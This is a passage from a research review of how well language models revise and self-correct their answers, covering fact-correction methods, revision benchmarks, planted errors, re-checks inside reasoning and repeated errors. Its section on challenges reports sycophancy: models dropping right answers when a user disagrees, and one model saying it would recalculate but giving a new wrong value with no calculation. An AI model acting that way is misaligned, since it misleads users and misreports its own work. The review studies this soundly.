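All three judges marked fewer answers as faulty after deletion than after rewriting, but the gain depended heavily on the judge. Deletion lowered the share of faulty answers by 39 percentage points according to Qwen and by 4 according to Gemma. The judges were also far too strict. Of the answers that human annotators had marked as clean, Qwen marked 26 percent as clean, Llama 22 percent and Gemma 2 percent. A judge that marks nearly every answer as faulty can hardly detect an improvement. Deletion also has an advantage on this measure because a shorter answer contains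 fewer passages that a judge could mark as faulty.

The human annotations give a firmer basis for estimating how many sound claims deletion would remove. Mulakkayala and colleagues could match 6,921 claims to these annotations. The verifier flagged 1,035 of the 1,206 unsupported claims, but also 1,549 of the 5,715 sound ones. Deleting every flagged claim would lower the share of unsupported claims from 17 to 4 percent, but it would also remove 27 percent of the sound claims, or about three for every two unsupported claims removed.

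The procedures also edited 83.5 percent of the answers that annotators had marked as clean. On average, deletion kept 75 percent of the text in these answers, and rewriting 90 percent. The amount of text kept is a poor guide to quality. A third procedure, which used only substitution and deletion, replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambience with a sentence from the document about its confusing menu, and the replacement counted as text kept.

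A model that re-checks itself has no document to test its rewrites against. Without one, the filter that rejected nearly half of the proposed rewrites here would be much weaker, so more new errors could get through. Deletion doesn't have this problem, but how many true claims it removes depends on the check, with or without a document.

### Correction with search results

A method with access to the web should avoid losing true content if the loss comes only from a lack of evidence. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that splits an answer into claims, runs a Google search for each, and uses the passages that support or contradict a claim to estimate how likely it is to be true. A language model then revises the answer, given the false and unverified claims and the relevant passages.

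Human annotators compared 30 answers with FactCorrector's corrected versions. The original answers contained an average of 2.3 wrong claims and 4.4 right ones. FactCorrector corrected 67.4 percent of the wrong claims and left 26.4 percent wrong or only partly corrected. It fully preserved 60.9 percent of the right claims, partly preserved 9.2 percent and lost 27.7 percent. In an average answer, it therefore corrected about one and a half wrong claims and lost just over one right claim.

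A lost claim isn't necessarily a harmful change in the strict sense, because the revision may have left it out without replacing it with anything false. The sample is small, and results varied widely between answers, with standard deviations of 35 to 39 percentage points for the two main figures. Many of the errors may have been easy to correct, because a model wrote half of the dataset's answers after being told to make them false. For example, one of these answers included the claim that Bitcoin's creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, stayed anonymous by using his real name.

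The corrections also added material and tended to be longer than the originals. With the model Mixtral, the average number of claims rose from 8 to 15 on one set of questions. A false three-sentence explanation of polarised sunlight and rainbows became a long paragraph on reflection inside water drops. Adding well-supported sentences raises the share of supported claims even if the revision drops some correct claims from the original.

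### Revision from memory alone

Recent tests of models correcting long text without outside evidence are hard to find. Only five of the 116 works in Huang's review are mainly about revising claims, and none of those is from 2025 or 2026, although the review focuses on methods that alter a model's internal computations. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) lists long-form writing among the uses its tests don't cover.

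The closest test is a comparison condition in the FactCorrector study, in which Carnerero-Cano and colleagues gave a model a question and an existing answer and asked it to correct the answer from its own knowledge. They told the model not to copy the original, so the task was more like writing a new answer than making careful edits. The table shows the percentage of claims that search results supported before and after correction.

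| Model | Explanations for a general audience | Biographies | Answers on history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78 → 95 | 65 → 76 | 89 → 89 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 70 → 91 | 64 → 72 | 84 → 82 |
| Granite 4.0 small | 74 → 94 | 72 → 71 | 89 → 84 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62 → 72 | 56 → 33 | 69 → 42 |

The starting figures differ within a column because each model also helped to score the texts. The explanations include the deliberately false answers, which are unusually easy to improve. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also suspect the models had seen similar answers in training, because the questions come from a public Reddit forum.

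A model revised text that was entirely its own in only one of the twelve cases. Llama 3.3 revised its own answers on history, which left the share of supported claims at 89 percent and raised the number of claims from 21 to 23. This fits the break-even calculation, by which revising a text that is already mostly right can correct few claims but introduce many errors.

The worst results came from gpt-oss-120b, whose revised biographies had 36 claims on average, up from 16. By a rough estimate, supported claims rose from 9 to 12 and unsupported ones from 7 to 24. Some of the unsupported claims may be true details that the search didn't find. FactCorrector, which had search results to work from, brought the share of supported claims in the biographies to between 75 and 91 percent, depending on the model.

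These averages don't show which of the original true claims survived. That would require following each claim from the draft to the revision, as the annotators did for the 30 FactCorrector answers.

### Changes to text that was already correct

Error-free text is a useful test because every factual change to it is unnecessary. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues asked five models to correct 100 single statements, all true. When the models worked from memory, a judge found that only 17 to 40 percent of the rewritten statements kept their original meaning. The others weren't necessarily worse, since a true addition could also count as a change of meaning and the prompt discouraged copying. FactCorrector preserved the meaning of 60 to 97 percent, even though each statement came with one passage that supported it and one that contradicted it.

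*CLFEC* (Kai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models proofread Chinese paragraphs about current affairs, finance, law and medicine, some with inserted errors and some clean. Without search, four large models made between 0.33 and 0.46 edits per 100 characters of clean text, or about two per paragraph of average length. The clean text needed no edits, and the paragraphs with factual errors needed 0.33 per 100 characters.

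Many of the unnecessary edits concerned style, and the models often justified them with vague reasons such as "more formal". The study doesn't report how many of these edits changed a fact. Giving the models search results did not reliably reduce unnecessary edits. When the models checked language in one pass and then used search results to check facts in a second, they made 0.52 to 1.15 edits per 100 characters of clean text. Kai and colleagues attribute this partly to the second pass, which gives a model another chance to find something to change.

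Search did help with the inserted factual errors, such as a maximum fine given as 300,000 yuan when the legal maximum is 500,000. Without search, three of the models corrected 13 to 38 percent of the errors, and 9 to 24 percent of their edits were right. The published figures for the fourth model duplicate another result, probably by mistake. With search results and a single pass for both kinds of error, the same three models corrected 68 to 78 percent, and 18 to 56 percent of their edits were right. The scoring required an exact match, so some valid corrections counted as wrong.

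Models did worse when the same words contained both a spelling mistake and a factual error. One medical paragraph gave a misspelled diagnosis of urethritis, but the symptoms pointed to vaginitis. Models typically corrected the spelling but kept the wrong diagnosis.

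## Experiments on second answers: how often revision repairs and how often it harms

Short questions with known answers give the clearest count of the errors that revision introduces. When a model revises a biography, it can drop, soften or add claims, so it is often unclear which old and new claims to compare. The model gives one answer to a short question before revision and one after, and a program can grade both. Each question falls into one of four groups: right both times, wrong both times, repaired (wrong, then right) or spoiled (right, then wrong). These four counts give the recovery and harm rates.

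The rates don't carry over easily to prose. Suppose a revised text says that the Varnholt Bridge closed to cars in 1976 "after a fire". The corrected year is a repair, but the invented fire has no counterpart in the first version and fits none of the four groups. A question also directs the model to one claim, whereas in a long text the model has to find the doubtful claim first. And a model that changes its wrong answer to a yes-or-no question always ends up with the right one, but it can replace a wrong date with hundreds of other wrong dates. Recovery rates from yes-or-no questions therefore probably overestimate recovery for dates, names and figures.

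### Early tests and their flaws

In 2023, several research groups reported that models improved their answers by reviewing them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated some of these experiments without the answer key that had guided them. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer and then answered again. After two rounds of this, all four models were less accurate on every set of questions tested. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell only from 75.9 to 74.7 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but from 75.8 to 41.8 percent on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test. Reitich later reanalysed the study's GPT-4 results.

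The wrong options in CommonSenseQA often seem relevant to the question, and Huang and colleagues suspect that asking the model to review its answer pushed it to switch to one of them. Rewording the request reduced the loss but never raised accuracy above that of the first answers. With three different wordings, GPT-4 Turbo solved one to three fewer of 200 GSM8K problems than it had at first.

Much of the earlier success came from using the answer key to stop revision as soon as the answer was right. Under that rule, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8 to 89.7 percent on CommonSenseQA. But each question has five options, and being asked to revise reveals that the last choice was wrong. Guessing at random among the remaining options would correct half of the model's errors within two tries and raise its score to about 88 percent.

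Another flaw was a poor first prompt. One task used to test Self-Refine, a well-known revision method, was to write a text containing the words on a given list. With the original prompts, revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1, but the review prompt described the task more fully than the first prompt had. When Huang and colleagues put the full description in the first prompt, the model's first answer scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

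Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, found unfair tests of revision throughout the literature. Some researchers had models remove harmful content during revision but hadn't told them to avoid it in the first answer. Others let the model search the web only while revising, so their results show the value of searching rather than revising. Kamoi and colleagues argue that a fair test must start from the best answer the model can give with the same information. A claim that revision is better than other methods also needs a comparison in which each method uses the same amount of computation. For example, when Huang and colleagues had copies of GPT-3.5 debate their answers, the debate reached 83.0 percent on GSM8K with nine responses, while a majority vote among nine independent responses reached 88.2 percent.

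By these standards, Kamoi and colleagues found no major study in which a model's own feedback improved its answers on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as lists that can be checked entry by entry, as in Chain-of-Verification, and the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24. Models could not be relied on to produce accurate feedback on their own answers, though they could generally use reliable feedback when given it.

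### Revision by 29 open models

Zhang's September 2026 study gives a much broader count, covering 29 models with openly available weights and three benchmarks. A "setting" is one model on one benchmark.

| Benchmark | Task | Settings in which revision lowered accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 20 of 28 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 10 of 28 |
| Corr2Cause | Whether stated correlations support a causal claim | 9 of 26 |

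Four settings show how differently the same kind of revision can turn out:

| Setting | Right at first | Repaired | Spoiled | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 230 of 1,319 | 381 | 44 | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 1,049 of 1,319 | 130 | 44 | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, BoolQ | 2,807 of 3,270 | 96 | 40 | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 |
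| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | 2,921 of 3,270 | 122 | 159 | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 |

The two Llama models repaired the same share of their errors. The smaller one changed nearly a fifth of its right answers to wrong ones but still gained 25.5 points, because it started with few right answers. The larger one changed a much smaller share but lost accuracy, because it started at 89 percent. At that level, the share of errors repaired must be more than eight times the share of right answers lost for accuracy to rise, and it was only about six times.

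The large gain on GSM8K probably reflects weak first answers more than effective revision. Qwen 2.5 72B, for example, starts at 40.9 percent in Zhang's data, but in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), Silver, Sun and colleagues report 95.1 percent for the same model on the same benchmark. The cause of the gap isn't clear, although one run that Zhang documents limited the model to 256 tokens, which leaves little room to work through a problem. Weak first answers make revision look better than it is, the unfairness that Kamoi and colleagues described.

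A different problem with Corr2Cause is that models can score well by always answering "no". Three models scored exactly 84.77 percent with their first answers, almost certainly for this reason. No model scored above 85.3 percent before or after revision. The largest gain took Qwen3-Coder-30B from 56.1 to 83.7 percent, still slightly below the score for always answering "no". The revision prompt told models to correct any answer that the premises did not justify, so it may simply have made them say "no" more often.

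These two problems affect BoolQ less, since most models started above 80 percent and no constant answer would score that well. Revision also did worst on BoolQ. Devstral 2, a 123-billion-parameter model, fell from 91.4 to 30.5 percent. That is well below what guessing would score on yes-or-no questions, so the model must have reversed most of its right answers or given answers that the program could not read.

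Zhang also used BoolQ to test whether the wording of the request matters. Eleven models revised the same first answers under five instructions. These ranged from telling the model to keep the answer unless the passage directly contradicted it to telling it to switch if the earlier reasoning had any plausible weakness. Average accuracy fell under all five, and fell least under a neutral request to double-check. The more forceful requests to switch added more harmful changes than repairs.

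Zhang acknowledges that the records behind these figures are incomplete. He could recompute the counts from matched individual answers in only two GSM8K settings, and both raise doubts about what the scores measure. OLMo 3 7B had 533 right answers both before and after revision, but this was because the scoring rule kept the first answer unless the model explicitly changed it, and 432 of the answers were kept only by that default. Phi-4-reasoning-plus repaired 27 answers and spoiled 31, but about half of its first attempts hit the length limit before the reasoning finished. Prompts and scoring rules also differed between settings, so the figures are a poor basis for ranking models.

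### Rules for when to revise

If revision helps on some questions and hurts on others, a program might be able to choose which answers to revise. Zhang trained small classifiers to make that choice from the first answer alone, using features such as the model's confidence, the length of the answer and whether it had the expected format. The training used questions with known answers, but the trained classifiers also work on questions whose answers are unknown.

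The best example of the rule helping is Qwen 2.5 7B on BoolQ, which scored 80.8 percent with its first answers, 72.3 percent when it revised all of them, and 86.0 percent when the rule chose which to revise. The rule allowed 276 repairs and 106 harmful changes. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, the rule added only 0.6 points to the gain from revising everything. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, the rule left accuracy at 56.1 percent, blocking the entire 27.6-point gain from revising everything.

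Learned rules for when to revise beat both never revising and always revising in 19 of 25 runs on BoolQ, but in only 5 of 28 on GSM8K and 5 of 25 on Corr2Cause. The median gain over never revising was half a percentage point or less on each benchmark. Such a rule has to predict whether a second attempt will be correct, not just whether the first answer is wrong, because an uncertain wrong answer may well stay wrong after revision.

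Zhang also had a program choose whether to keep every answer, revise every answer or apply the learned rule in each setting. The chosen policy still scored below the first answers in 10 of 82 settings. Even these modest results could be too favourable, because Zhang could not confirm for every setting that the questions used to test a rule were separate from those used to build it. He calls the results exploratory.

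### Tasks whose answers are easy to check

A study from June 2026 found revision much more helpful. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues tested five models on logic puzzles, hard reasoning questions and word games. Pooled over the models, revision improved the results on every benchmark. The contrast between two of them is the most informative part. SAT puzzles ask for true or false values that satisfy a logical formula, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a collection of expert-level questions, of which the study used text-only multiple-choice ones. The table gives percentages of all items:

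| Model | SAT: repaired | SAT: spoiled | HLE: repaired | HLE: spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5 | 2.1 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5 | 0.4 | 15.0 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6 | 0.4 | 15.5 | 8.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0 | 0.0 | 10.6 | 9.3 |

An easy check exposes errors and also protects right answers. SAT puzzles, for example, are hard to solve but easy to check. A small one might have three conditions: A or B is true; A is false or C is true; and at least one of B and C is false. With many more variables, finding values that satisfy every condition can mean searching through an enormous number of combinations, but checking a proposed answer only means reading down the list. If the model proposed that A, B and C are all true, it would find that the last condition fails. If it proposed that A and C are true and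 B is false, it would find that every condition holds and have no reason to change its answer.

A multiple-choice question about an obscure field offers no such shortcut, because judging an answer takes the same knowledge as giving one. Gemini Pro's HLE percentages correspond to 17 repairs and 15 harmful changes in 161 questions. Only 55 of its first answers were right, so it spoiled 27 percent of its right answers and repaired 16 percent of its wrong ones. It gained two right answers overall only because so many of its first answers were wrong. At the same rates, a model that started at 70 percent accuracy would lose about 14 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 started with 11 percent right and kept less than a quarter of those, which looks more like repeated guessing than correction.

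Low starting accuracy could explain the gains on HLE but not those on SAT, where Claude Haiku 4.5 started at 76 percent and Gemini Pro at 97 percent. Neither model changed a correct SAT answer to a wrong one. How easy an answer is to check therefore seems to matter apart from starting accuracy. Ease of checking also helps to explain Zhang's results on BoolQ, where checking an answer means reading the passage and answering the question again.

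Stav and colleagues found that in BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, revision tended to help more on the types of task whose answers two language models rated as easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 would be a perfect match in order). In the word game Codenames, where a clue has no definite right answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99 percent of turns, and its score fell.

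The study did not compare revision with other ways of using the same amount of computation, such as a majority vote. Its strongest result also has limited practical value, because a short program can check a SAT answer without error. Few claims in a biography or a legal brief are as easy to check without outside sources.

### Finding an error and fixing it

To correct an answer, a model has to recognise that it is wrong and produce a better one. Li (2026) measured these abilities separately in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*. Three older models attempted 500 of the harder GSM8K problems, and Li collected their wrong solutions. In separate prompts, each model then judged whether its solution was correct, tried to correct it, and tried again using its own hint about where the error was. In a last test, each model had up to three rounds of checking and solving again.

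| Model | Wrong solutions | Judged wrong | Repaired | Repaired with hint | Repaired within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 137 | 45 | 26 | 114 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 15 | 43 | 19 | 90 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 17 | 5 | 8 | 6 |

GPT-3.5 recognized most of its wrong solutions as wrong but failed to repair at least 92 of those. Claude 3 Haiku repaired at least 28 wrong solutions that it had judged correct, presumably because it solved the problem again when asked for a correction. A model can fix an error without identifying it, so asking for another attempt may help more than diagnosing the error.

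Li draws two conclusions that the counts don't fully support. The first is that stronger models repair a smaller share of their errors because those errors are deeper, in the set-up of a problem rather than the arithmetic. But DeepSeek made only 30 errors, and the 95 percent confidence interval for its repair rate, 6 to 35 percent, includes the rates of the other two models. The second is that hints hurt every model, but DeepSeek repaired eight solutions with hints and five without. Hints did lower the number of repairs for the two weaker models, possibly because they pointed to the wrong step.

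All of these tests started from wrong solutions, so they could not detect whether revision harms correct ones. A model that called every solution wrong would get a perfect score on the judging test, and the three-round procedure might have made many correct solutions wrong if Li had included any.

### Planted errors

When a model fails to correct its own mistake, it may lack the necessary knowledge or not use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by planting the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. If the model corrects the error only in the user's message, it has the knowledge but does not apply it to its own reply.

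Tsui defines the blind spot as the share of this ability that disappears when the error is in the model's own reply:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}.$$

The blind spot averaged 64.5 percent across 14 open models without special training in reasoning. The errors ranged from obviously wrong sums to faulty steps in long solutions. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training examples, which mostly show polished answers and rarely show anyone noticing a mistake midway. Training one small model on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76 percent. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length before answering, had little or no blind spot.

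This suggests that presenting the doubtful sentence as someone else's could improve a re-check. But the benefit was small for errors that models had made themselves. When Tsui showed models their own uncorrected errors in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. Planted errors are easier to catch because most are mistakes the model would not have made. Every test item also contains an error, so the tests don't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer.

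Silver and colleagues planted errors in the middle of a solution. Each of seven models wrote the first 100 tokens, another model altered a number, an operation or a key phrase, and the first model continued as if it had written the altered text itself. In one example, the problem gives overtime pay as 1.2 times the normal rate and the altered solution uses 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B calculated an hourly rate of $15, noted that the problem specifies 1.2, and corrected the rate to $12. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems solved:

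| Model | Without a planted error | With a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning) | 95.2 | 66.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 96.4 | 89.3 |

The small models usually carried the error through to the end, while R1 recovered almost completely. QwQ's recovery depended on the style of the text it was continuing. It solved only 24 percent of the problems when it continued an altered solution that another model had started, because it often failed to begin the self-questioning it had learned in training. Silver and colleagues warn that errors of this kind may be unusually easy to find. A model can check the wrong overtime rate against a number in the question, but the text contains nothing that contradicts an invented date of death.

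### Re-checks inside a model's reasoning

Reasoning models already re-check their work before they answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured what this re-checking achieves for eight such models on five sets of mathematics problems. They found every point where the written reasoning reached a possible final answer and compared each answer with the next.

More than 90 percent of these re-checks left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2 percent turned a wrong answer into a right one. Keeping a right answer isn't a fault, so the effect on accuracy is a better measure. The text after the first candidate answer took up 17 to 48 percent of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the model. If a fifth of the first answers were wrong, a gain of 3 points would mean that re-checking reduced the number of errors by about 15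 percent. These re-checks did slightly more good than harm for every model, unlike most of the separate revisions on BoolQ.

In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), R1's checking after its first answer corrected only five failed answers, and all five corrections concerned the format. This seems at odds with R1's recovery from planted errors. R1 probably recovered because it could solve nearly all of the problems in the planted-error test, so it could correct an error that someone else had inserted. When its own reasoning leads to a wrong answer, a re-check uses the same reasoning again.

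Training on re-checks can still be useful. Kang and colleagues trained two models on solutions with either few or many re-checks, keeping the total amount of text the same. Training on many re-checks rather than few raised first-answer accuracy by 3.75 points, while the contribution of later corrections grew by only 0.3 points. The researchers suggest that the extra re-checks give the model examples of several ways to solve the same problem.

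In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied how four open reasoning models check their intermediate steps. In the results for Qwen3-8B, about 85 to 95 percent of these checks only confirmed the step, and the model made relatively more of them on easier problem sets. To skip unnecessary checks, Long and colleagues recorded which past checks had found an error. When the model began a check similar to ones that had found none, a program inserted a short instruction to move on. This reduced token use by up to 20.3 percent at about the same accuracy. Kang and colleagues used a cruder rule that stops the reasoning once a few plausible answers have appeared. It reduced token use by 24.5 percent but lowered accuracy by up to 2.9 percent.

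All of this evidence comes from mathematics and from open models with readable reasoning. The same analysis is impossible for some of the strongest models. For example, in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) could obtain the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only in encrypted form.

### Answers abandoned under challenge

The simplest way to request a re-check is to ask "Are you sure?" But a model may treat the question as a sign that the user disagrees. Researchers call a model's tendency to go along with the user *sycophancy*. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which this question alone changed 46 percent of answers on average, across ten models and seven classification tasks. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) used eleven challenges, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct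 yourself immediately", and found that models gave in more often to the more aggressive ones.

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested a neutral request separately from a challenge. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, got 119 of 200 trivia questions right. It then received one of several follow-up messages, always after the same first answer.

| Follow-up message | Repaired, of 81 wrong answers | Spoiled, of 119 right answers |
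|---|---|---|
| Answer again, but change only if sure of an error | 0 | 5 |
| "I think that's wrong" | 12 | 71 |
| A plausible wrong answer, stated plainly | 1 | 77 |

The bare challenge cut accuracy from 59.5 to 30 percent, with a recovery rate of 15 percent and a harm rate of 60 percent. It made the model change its answer without helping it find a better one. When the user disputed its answer and supplied the right one, the model repaired 65 errors, but it adopted wrong answers just as readily. Its agreement is therefore little evidence that the user is right.

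Asking again up to the tenth turn repaired three of the 81 wrong answers, and asking in a fresh conversation repaired none. The fresh conversation was a weak test, however, because Tran used greedy decoding. When Tran let the model abstain, it did so on 94 percent of the persistent errors, but also on 62 percent of the answers that had stayed right. In tests on four models, supplying a retrieved sentence that contained the answer repaired 67 to 76 percent of persistent errors, while a retrieved sentence without the answer repaired 2 to 12 percent.

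More recent commercial models respond differently to being challenged. Huang and Zhang tested eleven of them, replaying each conversation with and without the challenge to separate its effect from ordinary variation between samples. On moral questions, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often after the user stated the opposite opinion, but only 5 points more often after a mild challenge that stated no opinion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the reverse pattern, with an increase of 3 points after the opposite opinion and 15 after the mild challenge. Moral questions have no answer key, so these figures measure only how easily a model changes its answer, not whether the change is an improvement.

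Huang and Zhang also gave six of the models arithmetic questions with two possible answers. A mild challenge made Claude Sonnet 4.6 give up wrong answers 65 percentage points more often than right ones, because it recalculated. Without a challenge, 15 percent of its replies showed calculations, but 70 to 91 percent did under four of the six polite follow-ups, and most of those replies ended with the right answer.

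Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, gave up right answers 16.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones when the user stated the opposite answer with fair confidence. When it replied without showing calculations, it switched to the other answer 98 percent of the time. In one case, it had correctly worked through 54 rounds of a calculation. After the user disagreed, it said it would recalculate, but it gave a new, wrong value without showing any calculation.

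## Measurements of errors that do not vary: the main blind spot

A re-check can't catch an error that the model repeats in every new version, such as the wrong closing year for the Varnholt Bridge. How much this matters depends on how many of a model's errors repeat. In the SimpleQA re-check by Kalai and colleagues, the second answer agreed with about a third of the wrong first answers, for both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. Other researchers have since counted repeated errors with stricter tests, looked for their causes and tried other ways to catch them.

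### How common repeated errors are

The term "self-consistent error" comes from *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025). In their test, a model answers a question once with greedy decoding and 15 more times at temperature 0.5. A wrong first answer counts as a self-consistent error if all 16 answers entail one another, and as an inconsistent error otherwise.

The number of errors that count as self-consistent depends on the sampling temperature. Suppose a model at temperature 1 gives a wrong year 90 percent of the time and one other year 10 percent of the time. There is then a 21 percent chance that 15 samples all give the wrong year. At temperature 0.5, each sample gives the wrong year 98.8 percent of the time, and the chance that all 15 do so rises to 83 percent. The same error would therefore usually count as self-consistent at temperature 0.5 but not at temperature 1.

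Tan and colleagues counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors on science and trivia questions in five Qwen 2.5 models (3 to 72 billion parameters) and four Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion). Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. A re-check would therefore catch a smaller share of the larger models' errors, even though those models made fewer errors overall.

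Harder questions produce more confident mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) uses 265,000 samples that 53 people on a graduate computer science course drew from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question at temperature 1. One of the two question sets was GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options each. The table counts each person's result on each question as one entry.

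| Model, on GPQA Diamond | Majority answer right | Entries with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning first | 58% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1 agreed with itself more often than the mini model but was no more accurate, so its agreement was weaker evidence that an answer was right. By Bayes' rule, these figures imply that high agreement multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 1.2 for GPT-4.1, 1.6 for the mini model and 1.9 for the mini model with reasoning. In the SimpleQA re-check with Gemini 3 Pro, a single matching answer multiplied the odds by 2.7.

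Many of these errors recurred even though each person wrote their own prompts. On 28 percent of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for everyone who tried the question, usually two or three people. Ding notes that a few of the answer keys may be wrong, so some of these apparent errors may be right answers.

Some of the agreement was on an option's position rather than its content. Ding shuffled the options on 48 of the questions and drew new samples. GPT-4.1 chose the same content as before on only 56 percent of these questions, and the mini model on 35 percent. Both models chose option D too rarely, whatever it contained. Shuffling would expose such errors, but a date in a biography has no answer letter, so this part of the result may not apply to ordinary prose.

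Ding also tested three newer Claude models on 48 GPQA questions, with ten samples per question. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80 percent agreement on 88 percent of the questions and was wrong on 36 percent of those. The corresponding error rates were 20 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 43 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates are probably higher than the models' usual ones. Opus 4.7 got only 58 percent of the questions right, whereas the older Claude 4 Sonnet got 72 percent of the full set right in Goel and colleagues' experiment. The selected questions may have been unusually hard, or the prompts may have left too little room for reasoning.

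### Which detectors miss them

Tan and colleagues tested four kinds of detector on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each test set contained correct answers and only one kind of error. The table gives the range of AUROC across four models and two question sets.

| Detector | Varying errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
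| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe of the model's internal activity | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy fails on repeated errors almost by definition, because samples that all have the same meaning get the lowest possible score, zero. A right answer can tie with such an error but can't look less suspect, so the AUROC can't exceed 0.5. The two results slightly above 0.5 probably arose because the detector scored different samples from those used to classify the errors. Results below 0.5 mean that some right answers varied and so looked more suspect than the errors.

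The other three detectors don't compare samples, yet they also did worse on repeated errors. Asking the model to judge its own answer worked less well than semantic entropy on varying errors in every comparison, but better on repeated errors in seven of eight, so the two checks partly complement each other. The probe, a small neural network trained on labelled answers, did best, but it needs access to the model's internal activity, which commercial services generally don't provide.

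Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, tested whether detectors separate right answers from wrong ones or stable answers from unstable ones. They changed the prompt, for example by reordering the options or rephrasing the question, instead of drawing random samples. An answer counted as stable if two randomly chosen versions of the prompt gave the same answer at least 80 percent of the time.

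One example concerns a pregnant woman who may have Lyme disease. Llama 3 8B chose different drugs depending on the order of the options. The version trained to follow instructions chose tetracycline every time, despite its known risks in pregnancy. Both models were wrong on the original question, but reordering the options would reveal only the first model's error.

Accuracy does not reveal this difference. Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct both scored about 35 percent on Med-HALT, a set of medical exam questions. Changing the prompt altered Llama 2's answer on 61 percent of the questions and Llama 3's on 31 percent.

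Ganesh and colleagues then compared the average scores of four detectors, including a version of SelfCheckGPT, across 16 models and three benchmarks. Scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of 12 comparisons, and between right and wrong answers in six. Because half of the tests for correctness were significant, their conclusion that the detectors measure consistency and not correctness is too strong. The clearest support for it comes from TruthfulQA, the set of questions about popular misconceptions, on which all four detectors separated stable from unstable answers but none separated right from wrong.

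*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) also uses the model's token probabilities to classify errors. Each cell of the table names a type of error and the checks that could detect it. A judge here is a model that assesses whether the answer is true.

| | Answer changes between samples | Same answer in every sample |
|---|---|---|
| High token probability | Drift: consistency check, judge | Entrenched: only a judge with independent training |
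| Low token probability | Confabulation: consistency check, token probabilities, judge | Knotted: token probabilities, judge |

A re-check can catch errors in the middle column but misses those in the last column. Chauhan tested the scheme on Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Answers about obscure subjects fell most often into the confabulation cell (38 to 50 percent), while answers about popular subjects fell most often into the entrenched cell (53 to 87 percent). The result for popular subjects comes from only 45 questions.

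The scheme shows which checks have a usable signal, but those checks may still work poorly. On trivia questions, the best consistency check had an AUROC of 0.81 for Llama 3 8B and 0.65 for GPT-4o. The best judge of GPT-4o's answers also had an AUROC of 0.65, even though it was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from another company. For questions with no answer, the three models confidently invented one 88 to 93 percent of the time, and none of the detectors Chauhan tried on their outputs had an AUROC above 0.59.

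### Why models repeat errors

#### Misconceptions in the training text

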